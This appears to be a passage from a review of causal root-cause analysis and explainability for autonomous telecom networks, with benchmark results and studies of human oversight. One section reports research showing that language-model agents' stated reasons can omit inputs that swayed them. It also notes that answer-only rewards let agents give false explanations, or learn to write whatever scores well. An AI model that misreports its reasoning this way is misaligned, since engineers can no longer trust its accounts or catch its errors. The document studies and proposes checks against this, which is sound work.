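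Weighting and matching can give different answers that are both correct, because they average over different hours. In the running example, sleep adds 2 points in quiet hours and 20 in busy ones. Weighting averages over all hours and gives 11 points. Matching averages over the hours when the carrier actually slept, 80% of them quiet, and gives 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 20 = 5.6 points. An engineer who wants to know how many violations the present policy adds needs the 5.6-point figure, which means 28 extra violations in 500 hours. The 11-point figure compares sleep in every hour with no sleep at all.

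da Mata's estimate comes from real networks, but it depends on having recorded the important confounders, and no trial has confirmed it. It also assumes that one station's treatment does not affect another station's outcome. This is doubtful when the treatment is lower radio interference, since much of that interference comes from neighbouring stations.

Equipment makers are interested too. Banerjee, Nikou and Singh at Ericsson described causal methods for diagnosing radio problems and for controlling congestion on the links between radio units and the equipment that processes their signals. They say that causal models need less data and cope better with new conditions, but their summary gives no measurements. In *Towards Resilient and Autonomous Networks*, Wu, Wan and colleagues at Nokia (2026) propose a large model that would trace an incident across dozens of related metrics and explain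 its likely cause. They present this as a plan for 6G and do not test it. They also note that no deployed system yet has the coordinated software agents they envisage for radio networks.

| Work | Where its data came from | How its authors tested it |
|---|---|---|
| WISE | Live Google network | One real data-centre change, plus a small testbed |
| CausalSim | Live streaming service | Hidden data from real viewers, and a live deployment |
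| Veritas | Emulated streaming | Emulation with known capacity |
| Sage | Test clusters with artificial traffic | Deliberate faults |
| Budhathoki and colleagues | Simulations and river flows | Simulations and a river case study |
| da Mata's causal analysis | Live 4G and 5G networks | Statistical adjustment, with no trial |

### What goes wrong in practice

Network data often omits an important confounder. WISE's data did not include how busy Google's servers were, so WISE could not model the time they took to process a request. Tariq and colleagues accept that biased data can produce false arrows, but expect this to be uncommon because networks work similarly everywhere. They suggest learning a separate graph for each region and investigating any differences. This check would miss a confounder that acts the same way everywhere, such as the traffic surges in the earlier example.

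Feedback loops are another difficulty, because the usual causal graphs cannot contain them. When two services continuously send each other data, Sage merges them into one node. This keeps the graph free of loops, but Sage then can't identify which of the two services started the problem. The method in *Root Cause Analysis of Outliers in Unknown Cyclic Graphs* (Schkoda and Janzing, 2026) allows loops and doesn't require the graph to be known. It produces a shortlist containing the true root causes and any of their direct causes that are in a loop with them. It works only if the equations are linear, the disturbance is strong and the fault spreads by the same equations as normal changes do.

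Engineers can also remove a loop by treating each time step as a separate variable, but this fails if the log records less often than the controller acts. Suppose 100 busy hours begin with the second carrier asleep, and delay goes over the limit in 40 of them. The controller wakes the carrier within a minute each time, but the log records only whether the hour had a violation and whether the carrier was awake at the end of it. The log therefore counts all 40 of those hours as awake. In another 400 hours the carrier is awake throughout, and 80 of them have violations. In total, the log shows violations in 120 of 440 awake hours (27%) and in none of the 60 asleep hours. Sleep appears safe because the controller woke the carrier whenever delay went over the limit. Logging the exact time of each command and violation would prevent this error.

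Networks also keep changing. WISE assumes that causal relations stay the same after an intervention, but an upgrade can easily change them. Gan and colleagues tested Sage through six rounds of adding, changing and removing services. When they retrained it from scratch after an update, it lost almost all its ability to find faults until it had collected new data. It recovered much faster when they used the graph to retrain only the affected parts, which took between a few seconds and a few minutes. An autonomous network may change its own settings thousands of times in a few weeks, so even the faster method might fall behind if many of those changes alter how the network behaves.

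### Root-cause benchmarks

Benchmarks let researchers compare root-cause methods on recorded faults whose true cause is known. Each method uses measurements from around the time of the fault to rank the possible causes. *Anomaly Detection and Root Cause Analysis for Microservice Systems* (2026), a thesis that evaluates 21 such methods and nine discovery algorithms, warns that results on synthetic data may not reflect performance on real systems.

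Hu and colleagues reran 16 methods on three families of benchmarks. RCAEval covers three demonstration applications and has two separately collected data releases. PetShop covers four traffic scenarios. The table shows how often some of the methods ranked the true cause first, averaged over the applications or scenarios.

| Method | Causal? | RCAEval, first release | RCAEval, second release | PetShop |
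|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIRCA | Yes | 57% | 66% | 44% |
| RCD | Yes | 34% | – | 34% |
| CausalRCA | Yes | 31% | 19% | – |
| Counterfactual attribution | Yes | – | – | 21% |
| BARO, which ranks metrics by how much they changed | No | 71% | 29% | 20% |
| Metric furthest from its normal value | No | 56% | 68% | 25% |
| Simple threshold detector | No | 65% | 82% | 7% |
| Ranked correlation | No | – | – | 64% |

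Budhathoki and colleagues' counterfactual attribution did far worse on PetShop than ranked correlation, a simple baseline that comes with the benchmark. CIRCA, the best published method there, also scored lower than this baseline, although with only 68 cases that difference could be due to chance. On the second release of RCAEval, picking the metric furthest from its normal value did about as well as CIRCA.

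The third family, OpenRCA, includes a telecoms system. No method did well on it. The best average score, 0.19 out of 1, came from counting each component's abnormal metrics.

These results give causal methods some support, since CIRCA did reasonably well on all three datasets in the table, while each simple method that ran on all three did badly on at least one. But they also show that a causal graph is often unnecessary for finding a deliberately introduced fault. Orchard, Okati and colleagues (2025) offer a reason in the later version of the paper on missing structural knowledge. They proved that a mildly unusual measurement is unlikely to cause a much more unusual one, provided the graph has at most one path between any two variables. The most abnormal measurement is therefore often a good place to start looking.

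Small changes in the data or software can also reverse the rankings. For one RCAEval application, BARO ranked the true cause first in 85% of cases in the first release, but in only 7% in the second. The second release added measurements of disk activity, and BARO nearly always ranked the database's disk first. The true cause was still among its top three in 96% of cases, so the drop would have made little difference to an engineer with time to check three candidates.

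In another case, a newer version of a software library made CausalRCA fail without an error message. It returned the metrics in the input file's column order, and the benchmark would have scored this like any other ranking. An operator can test for this failure by shuffling the columns and checking that the ranking stays the same.

Hu and colleagues suggest comparing a method's average lead with the standard deviation of that lead across applications to judge whether it is likely to hold for every application. Leads larger than their standard deviation held in every application in 14 of 15 comparisons, while smaller leads reversed in at least one application in 6 of 8. Published rankings usually omit this standard deviation, so an operator choosing a method should calculate it or, better, test the method on faults from its own network.

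Even a perfect score on a benchmark for finding broken services would be little evidence that a method can estimate how putting the carrier to sleep affected delay. Carrier sleep is routine, so a method that searches for unusual behaviour may never identify it as a possible cause.

### Working with an incomplete model

Operators can answer some questions without the full graph. To estimate the effect of sleep, for example, an engineer only needs to know enough variables to block the back-door paths. WISE lets engineers supply part of the graph and learn the rest. If they disagree about an arrow, they can calculate the effect under each version. Sleep raises the violation rate by 11 points if load affects sleep, but lowers it by 5.2 points if sleep affects the recorded load instead. That range is too wide to act on, but engineers now know which arrow is worth investigating.

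Sensitivity analysis estimates how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to account for an apparent effect. In the simplest case, the bias equals the difference in the confounder's frequency between the two groups, multiplied by its effect on the outcome. In the earlier example, surges occurred in 60% of busy hours when the carrier was asleep and 20% when it was awake, and they raised the violation rate from 10% to 60%. The bias is therefore 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, or 20 percentage points, which accounts for the whole apparent effect of sleep in busy hours. If the difference in surge frequency had been half as large, surges would have accounted for only 10 points, and sleep would still have looked harmful.

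Such numbers are hard to judge in isolation, so da Mata describes a plot that compares the hidden confounder with the recorded ones. In the running example, failing to adjust for load changes the estimated effect from +11 to −5.2, a bias of 16.2 points. A hidden confounder about two thirds as strong as load, acting in the opposite direction, could therefore cancel the 11-point effect. The engineer then has to decide whether the log could be missing a confounder that strong.

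A small experiment may settle the matter more easily than a better model. To test whether sleep doubles violations in busy hours, the operator could randomise whether cells sleep during some of those hours. If the hours are independent, about 80 in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference between violation rates of 40% and 20%. If sleep does double the rate, the trial would cause about 16 extra violations, a modest harm for a rule that may apply to thousands of cells. The operator could reduce that harm by randomising only close decisions, such as those where the load forecast is just above or below the controller's threshold. The result would then apply mainly to hours like those.

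No operator should randomise changes that could cut off emergency calls. Engineers have to rely on simulation and their knowledge of the network for these changes. If a causal model's predictions differ widely under different plausible graphs, it is safer to leave the decision with a person.

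## Reasons stated by language-model agents

When an engineer takes over a difficult decision, the controller may already have written an explanation of the case. Suppose a language-model agent puts a second carrier to sleep and adds the note "Load will stay low until six, so I put the carrier to sleep, which will not affect delay." The note contains one claim about the controller, that it acted because of the forecast, and one about the network, that sleep will not affect delay. Either could be false. The agent may have acted because a ticket mentioned an energy target, and sleep may well affect delay.

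An agent's stated reasons are more output from the same language model, and nothing ensures that they reflect the model's computation or the network's measurements. A feature attribution, by contrast, comes from running the model on chosen inputs, and a causal model's answers follow from its equations and the log. Stated reasons are also fluent and full of causal phrases such as "because" and "led to", so an engineer can easily mistake them for findings. Ericsson's *Trustworthy AI for Telecom Systems* warns that a language model's step-by-step explanations of its output are prone to the usual reliability problems of such models.

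### Testing whether stated reasons are faithful

Many models write out their thinking before they give a visible answer. To test whether this reasoning is faithful, researchers change an input that affects the answer and see whether the reasoning mentions it. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes the usual procedure:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
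2. Ask again with a hint, such as a line claiming that a Stanford professor favours a different option.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option.
4. Check whether its reasoning acknowledges the hint.

Changing a model's input and observing the effect on its output gives causal evidence about the model. *Thought Branches* (2025) credits Turpin and colleagues (2023) and Chen and colleagues (2025) with showing that a model's written reasoning can omit information that influenced its answer.

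*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports 10,506 cases in which a hint influenced an open-weight reasoning model. In 55.4% of them, the hint appeared in the model's thinking but not in its visible answer. It appeared in both places in 32.4% of cases, in neither in 11.8%, and only in the answer in 0.5%. An engineer who read only the answers would therefore see the hint in about a third of cases, while one who read the thinking would see it in about 88%. An operator that stores only its agents' final answers is probably discarding the more informative part of their output.

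These percentages depend heavily on the scoring method. In *Lie to Me* (2026), a language model acting as judge rated 69.7% of the reasoning faithful, while a pipeline based partly on keyword matching gave 82.6%. In the same paper, models from every family tested acknowledged social pressure less often than hints that involved breaking rules. This is worrying for networks, where a ticket may well include a manager's guess about the cause.

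*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that reasoning can be faithful without naming the hint. Mentioning the hint is also weak evidence that the model used it, because the model may bring it up in a final check without having relied on it. *Thought Branches* suggests that a hint may act as a slight bias over many steps. Each written step might then have contributed to the answer, and the account would be more incomplete than invented. The omission still matters to an engineer if the missing input is the one that was wrong.

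An operator could run this test on its own agent by adding the sentence "the supplier suspects the fibre link" to a hundred old trouble tickets, then counting how often the diagnosis changes and how often the agent mentions the added sentence.

### How well agents diagnose faults

Whether an agent's reasons are true of the network is a separate question. Most of the evidence comes from fault-diagnosis benchmarks.

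*Reasoning Language Models for Root Cause Analysis in 5G Wireless Networks* (Sana, Piovesan and colleagues, 2025) introduced TeleLogs, a set of simulated drive tests. In each test, a vehicle carries a phone through a 5G network, and the download speed falls below 600 megabits per second. The model is given the measurements and antenna settings and must pick one of eight causes, such as an antenna tilted too far down or a vehicle going faster than 40 km/h. Open-source reasoning models did poorly, but a 32-billion-parameter model got over 95% right after special training.

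Training began with worked explanations that other language models had helped to write. In the final stage, the model received a reward of 1 if it chose the right cause and 0 otherwise, so it could give a false explanation and still receive the full reward if it chose correctly.

Later work on TeleLogs also scores the intermediate steps. In *Large Language Models (LLMs) for Telecom Root Cause Analysis (RCA)* (2026), the model makes four checks in turn, each of which either identifies the cause or rules one out. If all eight causes are equally likely, the first check identifies the cause one time in eight and otherwise leaves seven candidates, so an average of 1/8 × 1 + 7/8 × 7 = 6.25 remain. After four checks, the average is 2.5. A small model trained this way was almost perfectly consistent on these checks. An engineer can verify them one by one, which is much easier than judging a page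 of free-form prose.

Benchmarks for cloud systems are harder. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) pooled 90 cases from eight public datasets, one of which includes a telecoms system. GPT-6.1 Sol, run through the coding agent Codex, ranked a true root cause first in 88.9% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 86.7%. The best method without a language model did so in 38.9%. Simple set-ups that let the model choose its own queries also beat five published agents that follow partly fixed procedures.

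In one of these cases, a misconfiguration cut off an online shop's inventory service, and the shopping-cart service that depended on it began to log errors. Two of the agents with fixed procedures blamed the cart. One never read the logs, and the other looked only at the calls each service received, so it missed a service that had stopped receiving any. An agent that chose its own queries found 1,291 log lines about refused connections and confirmed that requests to the inventory service had stopped. An engineer could easily have believed the wrong diagnosis, because the cart was in fact failing. *Towards In-Depth Root Cause Localization for Microservices with Multi-Agent Recursion-of-Thought* (2026) calls diagnoses that stop at a symptom "descriptively correct but causally incomplete".

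Scores vary widely with the task. *Can AI find the commit that broke prod?*, a benchmark by the software company Edge Delta, tests whether models can identify the code change that caused an incident. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon were right in all 108 trials. Eight of the 36 incidents were not caused by a code change, and on these the older Claude Haiku 4.5 was right in only 29% of trials. It mostly named a code change as the cause instead.

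By contrast, the best score on Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark* in late November 2026 was 56.2%, by GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA* (2026), an agent scores zero if it misses any root cause. Otherwise, its score is the share of its listed causes that are correct, so an agent that lists the true cause and one symptom scores 50%. In the first results, from May, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview averaged 83 turns per task and scored 30%, while GPT-5.5 averaged 31 turns and scored 46%. Agents that investigated longer tended to add symptoms to their lists of causes.

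### Right diagnosis, wrong causal story

A benchmark that scores only the cause an agent names can't distinguish reasoning from what *A Multi-Dataset Benchmark for Evaluating LLM Agents in Microservice Failure Diagnosis* (2026) calls "keyword luck". Several benchmarks from 2026 therefore also score the agent's evidence or the path it gives from cause to symptom.

Fang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenRCA 2.0*, used 500 deliberately injected faults. Because they knew the cause of each failure, they could trace its effects forward instead of guessing backwards from the symptoms. On average across 11 models, agents named at least one correct service in 76.0% of cases, but connected it to the symptom by a verified causal path in only 61.5% of all cases. About one in five diagnoses that named a correct service therefore lacked a verified path. Agents found the exact set of root causes in only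 20.7% of cases.

Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fault Localization*, asked agents to draw the path a fault had taken between services, and scored the links:

F1 = 2 × (links in both the agent's path and the true path) / (links in the agent's path + links in the true path)

If both paths have three links and share two, the score is 4/6, or 0.67. Within the same agent framework, Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the root cause in 90.0% of cases and Qwen3.5-Plus in 79.2%. But in the cases they got right, the two models traced how the fault spread about equally well, with average link scores of 0.67 and 0.66.

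Lu and colleagues also examined the runs in which these two models named the wrong cause. The agent claimed that a fault had passed between two services without testing that link in 54.0% of Sonnet's failures and 68.3% of Qwen's. It misread what a measurement meant for the services on either side of a call in 86.0% of Sonnet's failures and 61.5% of Qwen's, which can lead it to reverse the direction of the fault in its diagnosis.

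*Cloud-OpsBench* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) checks whether agents collected enough evidence to justify their diagnosis. In one example, a service has no working back end because it accepts only programs labelled "production", and the available programs lack that label. An agent that sees the requirement can guess this without looking at the labels. The guess is correct, but the same symptom could have had another cause, which editing the requirement would not have fixed.

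| Benchmark | Agents tested | Right cause | Right cause with a verified path or complete evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRCA 2.0 | Average of 11 models | 76.0% (at least one correct service) | 61.5% |
| Cloud-OpsBench, online shop | GPT-5 | 68% | 35% |
| Cloud-OpsBench, ticket-booking system | GPT-5 | 68% | 39% |

A diagnosis based on incomplete evidence can still be useful, since an experienced engineer may also recognise a fault from one alarm. Conversely, on the online shop, the small model Qwen3-14B collected all the necessary evidence and still gave the wrong diagnosis in 21.7% of cases. GPT-5 is also more than a year old, and newer models may explain faults better. The high scores that Bi and colleagues and Edge Delta report for GPT-6 models don't show whether they do, because those scores are based on the final answer.

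### Checking an agent's claims before it acts

One proposed repair is to have other software check the agent's claims before the agent may act on them. *STAR* (2026) describes three checks on a causal path. Suppose an agent claims that putting a carrier to sleep in cell A at 2:00 crowded cell B and slowed it at 2:10. The software would check that:

- phones can move from A to B, according to the map of overlapping cells;
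- the sleep command came before the slowdown;
- traffic in B actually rose.

If a claim fails, STAR reruns the agent from the stage where the error began, because later stages inherit it.

Ericsson proposes giving agents a knowledge base of telecoms concepts and the network's actual configuration, and surrounding the agents with ordinary code that blocks forbidden actions. *A Tutorial on Cognitive Biases in Agentic AI-Driven 6G Autonomous Networks* (Chergui, Rezazadeh and colleagues, 2025) proposes that agents try their plans in a digital twin first and that a person approve irreversible steps. Its two experiments tested ways to reduce bias when agents negotiate over resources, but did not measure how often a twin catches a false claim.

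The best measurements come from fault diagnosis. Lu and colleagues built a prototype that adds a grounding step and a verification step to existing agents. It raised the share of correct diagnoses by 3.5 to 35.1 percentage points across every combination of agent, model and benchmark they tried. The wide range suggests that the benefit depends heavily on the agent. The trials measured diagnoses of recorded faults, so they don't show how many harmful actions such checks would prevent in a live network.

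Knowledge about a particular system also helps. Gopal and Krishnan (2026), in *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?*, gave a second agent the correct answers to past faults and asked it to find the evidence that the first agent had missed or misread. They turned its reports into rules about which measurements indicate which fault. On a separate deployment of the same system, the rules raised the share of fully correct diagnoses from 14.1% to 35.9%. Rules that people wrote with an AI assistant reached 24.4%. The method needs past faults with known causes, which a large operator may well have in its old tickets.

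If the operator's map omits a fibre link that two base stations share, the checking software will reject a true claim about a fault that affected both. A claim can also pass every check without being the reason the agent acted. *DataTrace* (2026) uses a score for evidence and reasoning as a training reward. This is better than rewarding the final answer alone, but an agent could learn to write whatever scores well.

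### What an action log can prove

An action log records each query the agent made, the reply, each command it sent, and the time of each. If separate software writes the log, the record doesn't depend on the agent's own account of what it did.

An engineer can use the record of an agent's tool calls to disprove a reason the agent states. If the agent writes "the logs show refused connections" but never opened the logs, the claim had no basis, even if it happens to be true. Wang and colleagues could detect correct guesses because they scored recorded tool calls instead of the agent's account of its reasoning.

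Confirming an agent's stated reason is harder, because the agent may read evidence and then ignore it. Lu and colleagues found that Sonnet followed up on the relevant evidence from its previous query in 54.3% of rounds, and Qwen in 24.9%.

Software can also search a long log for the step where things went wrong. *AgentTrace* (2026), which builds a causal graph from the records of several cooperating agents, identified the faulty step at the first attempt in 94.9% of 550 cases across ten domains, none of them telecoms. A language model given the same task chose the wrong step 173 times, and in 47.4% of those cases it picked the step where the fault became visible instead of the one where it began.

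If the log is complete enough to replay the case, an engineer can test why the agent acted. Cloud-OpsBench does something similar by storing the system's replies, so that every agent sees the same incident. The engineer could remove one line from the ticket and rerun the agent many times, because its results vary between runs. In Bi and colleagues' tests, the same model with the same tools scored 62%, 69% and 76% on three passes through the same cases. If the agent puts the carrier to sleep in 19 of 20 runs with the manager's guess in the ticket but in only 3 of 20 without it, the guess influenced the decision, even if the agent gave a different reason.

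## Whether explanations improve human oversight

An engineer may learn exactly why a controller recommends putting a carrier to sleep and still approve a bad decision. Researchers test whether explanations improve oversight by giving people the same automated advice with and without an explanation and comparing their decisions. Most participants so far have been members of the public doing online tasks, such as pricing apartments or solving mazes.

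### What researchers measure

| Measure | What researchers record |
|---|---|
| Accuracy with the system | The share of final decisions that are right |
| Over-reliance | The share of wrong advice that people accept |
| Under-reliance | The share of right advice that people reject |
| Ability to predict the system | How closely people can guess its output |
| Self-reported trust | People's own ratings, often on a five- or seven-point scale |

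The first three are linked. If the advice is right in a share q of cases, and rejecting wrong advice always leads to the right decision, then:

accuracy = q × (1 − under-reliance) + (1 − q) × (1 − over-reliance)

In an experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI was right 75% of the time. Participants with the simplest interface followed right advice in 67.8% of cases and overrode wrong advice in 43.8%. With the richest interface, the figures were 77.4% and 35.4%. These rates imply that accuracy rose from about 62% to 67%, still below the 75% participants would have reached by accepting all the advice. Accuracy rose because participants agreed more often with an AI that was usually right, but they were no better at telling right advice from wrong.

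If the AI had been right in only 40% of cases, the same changes in behaviour would have lowered accuracy by about one point. This matters at Level 4 because the controller is probably wrong more often in the flagged cases that reach an engineer than overall.

An explanation can raise trust while lowering accuracy, because it can make advice more convincing whether or not the advice is right. Accuracy can also rise while trust falls. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier experiment that pushed people to think harder, for example by making them wait for the AI's explanation. People performed best in the conditions they liked and trusted least. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025) reports a study of 288 people judging loan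 applications. Counterfactual explanations raised accuracy even though participants considered them less understandable, while feature-based explanations did not raise accuracy.

Many studies still rely on people's ratings of explanations. Ahn and Alikhani (2025), in *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, asked laypeople to rate six styles of explanation and found that preferences depended on the person and the situation. Such ratings may help a designer choose an explanation that people will read, but they don't show which explanation helps people catch errors. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) argues that researchers should also measure objective performance and how well people recover from the AI's mistakes.

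Predicting a system is also different from overseeing it, because an engineer who can predict that the controller will choose sleep still has to judge whether sleep is a good idea. In *CoAX*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) asked 335 people to guess a model's output from five inputs, such as the acidity and alcohol content of a wine. People who saw feature attributions generally did better than those who saw no explanation. In a smaller study with 20 students, all those who saw attributions came to add up the bars for and against each answer. With SHAP attributions, that total nearly reveals the answer.

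### Transparent models and missed errors

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments in which a total of 3,800 people estimated apartment prices, with help from a simple linear model. Participants who were given a model all saw the same predictions, but only some saw how it calculated them, such as by adding $350,000 for each bathroom. This explanation was faithful because it showed the model's actual calculation.

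In the first experiment, people who saw the arithmetic of a model that priced apartments from two inputs were the best at predicting its output. On ordinary apartments, however, they followed the model no more closely than people who saw only the output of a model with eight inputs. Everyone would have done better by copying the model. For the last apartment, which had one bedroom and three bathrooms, the model's price was far too high, and people who saw the arithmetic corrected this error less than those who did not.

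People who saw the two-input arithmetic also rated their confidence in the model a quarter of a point higher on a five-point scale, but they didn't follow the model any more closely. A second experiment, with prices cut to a tenth, confirmed the finding about missed errors but not the difference in confidence.

In the third experiment, participants estimated every price themselves before they saw the model, and seeing the arithmetic no longer made them worse at correcting errors. In the fourth, seeing the arithmetic made them worse again, but a message pointing out the unusual number of bathrooms largely removed the difference and improved estimates overall.

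Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the arithmetic overloaded people with information, so they didn't notice how odd the apartment was. The fourth experiment supports this. An engineer could similarly study a controller's reasoning so closely that they miss a load sensor reading zero during a festival.

### Explanations compared with a confidence score

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that earlier studies reporting benefits from explanations had mostly used an AI much more accurate than the participants, so anything that made people agree with it more would raise their accuracy. They therefore used an AI about as accurate as people, and tested 1,626 users on judging whether beer and book reviews were positive or negative and on answering law-school entrance questions.

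On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence score reached 89%. Those who also saw the most influential words highlighted by LIME reached 88%. People and AI together therefore did better than either alone, but the explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on this task or the other two.

When the AI was wrong, explaining its top answer made participants less accurate on the beer reviews and the entrance questions, but about 5% more accurate on the book reviews. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the AI's mistakes on book reviews were easier to spot, so participants learned to be more sceptical. Participants preferred explanations written by an expert, but these did not make them significantly more accurate.

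Explanations by language models seem to have the same problem. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that these explanations made people rely more on predictions, largely because they accepted more wrong ones. Accuracy did not meaningfully change. An agent's note about a sleeping carrier is this kind of explanation.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. Whether the AI's output came with an explanation made no significant difference.

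That last finding compares different experiments, which is a weakness. If researchers tended to add explanations to harder tasks, for example, the added difficulty could hide a benefit. Bansal and colleagues avoided this problem by assigning explanations at random, and they also found no benefit, though only on three tasks.

The relative skill of the person and the AI mattered much more. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues cite a study that tested the same set-up on different tasks:

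| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

People who are good at a task may also be good at knowing when to overrule the AI. If so, a network operator might improve oversight more by keeping its engineers in practice than by giving them better explanations.

### How much an explanation could have helped

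When an explanation has no effect, people may have ignored useful information, or there may have been nothing to gain. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, offer a way to tell the difference. They calculate the expected score of an ideal decision-maker who makes the best use of the inputs (R_X) and subtract the score of one who knows only the overall rates (R_∅):

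Δ = R_X − R_∅

Nobody working from those inputs can score higher than R_X, however good the explanation is. In the running example, suppose an engineer must say whether each cell-hour had a delay violation, knowing only its load and whether the second carrier was asleep. Someone who knows only the overall violation rate should always answer "no" and will be right 86.2% of the time. Knowing the load and carrier state doesn't change the best answer for any hour, because violations occur in at most 40% of hours even at high load with the carrier asleep. Δ is therefore zero, and no explanation based on these inputs could raise accuracy above 86.2%.

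The result changes if missing a violation is three times as bad as a false alarm. Always answering "no" then gives a penalty of 3 × 138 = 414 points over the 1,000 hours. Answering "yes" only for the 100 busy hours with a sleeping carrier produces 60 false alarms and misses 98 violations, for a penalty of 60 + 3 × 98 = 354. An explanation could therefore reduce the penalty by up to 60 points. It would not reduce it for an engineer who already treats those 100 hours as suspect, so Guo and colleagues also measure how much useful information people's unaided decisions leave out.

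An ideal decision-maker would gain nothing from an explanation, because it is calculated from inputs and a prediction that they already have. Explanations can help only people who don't make full use of that information, a group that must include any engineer looking at dozens of KPIs.

Guo and colleagues reanalysed Bansal and colleagues' review experiments and found that explanations changed accuracy by between −2 and +1 percentage points. The poor result was predictable, because most of the explanations contained almost no useful information that people had not already used in their own judgements.

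In the second experiment they reanalysed, on fake hotel reviews, highlighting the words that mattered to the AI raised people's accuracy by 10 points, and showing similar reviews raised it by 8. But highlighting random words raised it by 7, so the information in the real highlights probably doesn't account for the whole 10 points. Random highlights contain no information about whether a review is fake, so they probably worked by making people follow the AI more. That would raise accuracy if the AI was better at the task than people, as it was in two studies listed by Bansal and colleagues, where the AI was right about 87% of the time and people alone little more than half the time.

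### When checking is cheaper than solving

The leading account of these mixed results is that an explanation helps when it makes a wrong answer cheaper to detect than it would be by solving the task oneself. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of getting the answer right. In a simplified version, let w be the chance that the advice is wrong and B the benefit of catching an error. A person checks the advice if the effort is less than w × B. An explanation then reduces over-reliance when:

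effort of checking with the explanation < w × B < effort of solving the task alone

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five studies with 731 people, who had to choose which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI, usually 80% accurate, suggested an exit. Its explanation was a highlighted path to that exit. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

In small mazes, the highlighted path made no difference, presumably because people could easily solve the maze themselves. In the largest mazes, it reduced over-reliance, but written directions such as "left, left, up" did not, because they took too much effort to follow. Raising the bonus for a correct answer from 1 cent to 50 cents also reduced over-reliance, as the account predicts. The results for medium-sized mazes fit the account less well, since people over-relied more than in the small ones but the highlighted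 path did not clearly help.

In one version, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and over-reliance fell to zero. Only 15 people saw this version, so the true rate of over-reliance may well be higher, but the version is the clearest example of an explanation that makes an error obvious.

The account may also explain why some experiments with professionals have gone better. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) describes randomised experiments in which factory workers looked for defective products and radiologists looked for lung lesions on X-rays. Everyone saw the AI's score, and those who also saw a heatmap of the areas behind the score performed better. A radiologist can check the marked area for a lesion much more quickly than they can search the whole image again.

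Guo and colleagues dispute the related claim that an explanation helps only if it lets people verify the advice. A warning that the AI is unreliable on a certain type of case can prompt people to use their own knowledge, even though it doesn't show whether a particular answer is wrong. This is a fair objection to the view that explanations can help only by making answers easy to check, but it doesn't undermine the maze results.

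### An engineer with five minutes

Suppose a controller proposes putting the second carriers in 40 cells to sleep until six in the morning, and an engineer has five minutes to approve or reject the plan. Checking each cell's traffic, its neighbours and any local events might take an hour, so without help the engineer would have to decide on trust or instinct.

A SHAP chart showing that the traffic forecast mattered most would not help much, because the engineer would still have to find out whether the forecast was right. A list of the three cells where the current load is already well above the forecast would help more. Such a list is the nearest equivalent to the path turning blue. The engineer could check it in about a minute, keep the carriers in those cells awake, and approve the rest.

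The difference is even larger when errors are rare. If one proposed change in 50 is wrong and checking always catches it, ten-minute checks take more than eight hours of work per error caught, while 20-second checks take about 17 minutes.

The maze studies varied effort and pay, not deadlines, so applying their results to an engineer in a hurry is an inference. A deadline rules out slow checks, which should make quick checks more valuable, but people under pressure may skip the quick ones too.

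Network decisions are also harder to check than mazes. A maze's walls are visible on the page, but the harm from putting a carrier to sleep may not appear for hours. A display can quickly show that a forecast is out of date or that a neighbouring site is down, but operators can't easily use it to check a claim that sleep won't affect delay unless someone has already estimated that effect. In the maze studies, every wrong suggestion also came with a path that revealed the error. In a network, a list of suspicious cells may be empty because the plan is sound, or because nobody designed the display to look for what is wrong with it.

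Engineers may also copy one another. In the simulation in *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026), seeing colleagues use unchecked AI output led others to stop checking. Making checks visible reversed this, but making them easier did not reduce the harm from the resulting errors. The simulation used no data from real people, so it only justifies testing whether an operator should show its engineers how often their colleagues check.

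### Studies with engineers

Experiments that measure whether explanations help network engineers catch wrong decisions are very hard to find. Among the closest work, *Beyond Measurement Metrics* (2026) draws on two studies with network analysts and concludes that explanations need context and expert interpretation. Those studies were about understanding traffic classifiers, not approving or overriding decisions. Rezaei and colleagues argue that readable explanations let engineers validate or override a decision about an optical route, but the ratings they collected from two experts can't show whether this happens.

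The survey *AI-Based KPI Prediction Methods in Future 6G Networks* (2026) found that researchers often treat explanation as an add-on, such as a general ranking of inputs. It argues that staff need to know which settings to change when a predicted KPI gets worse.

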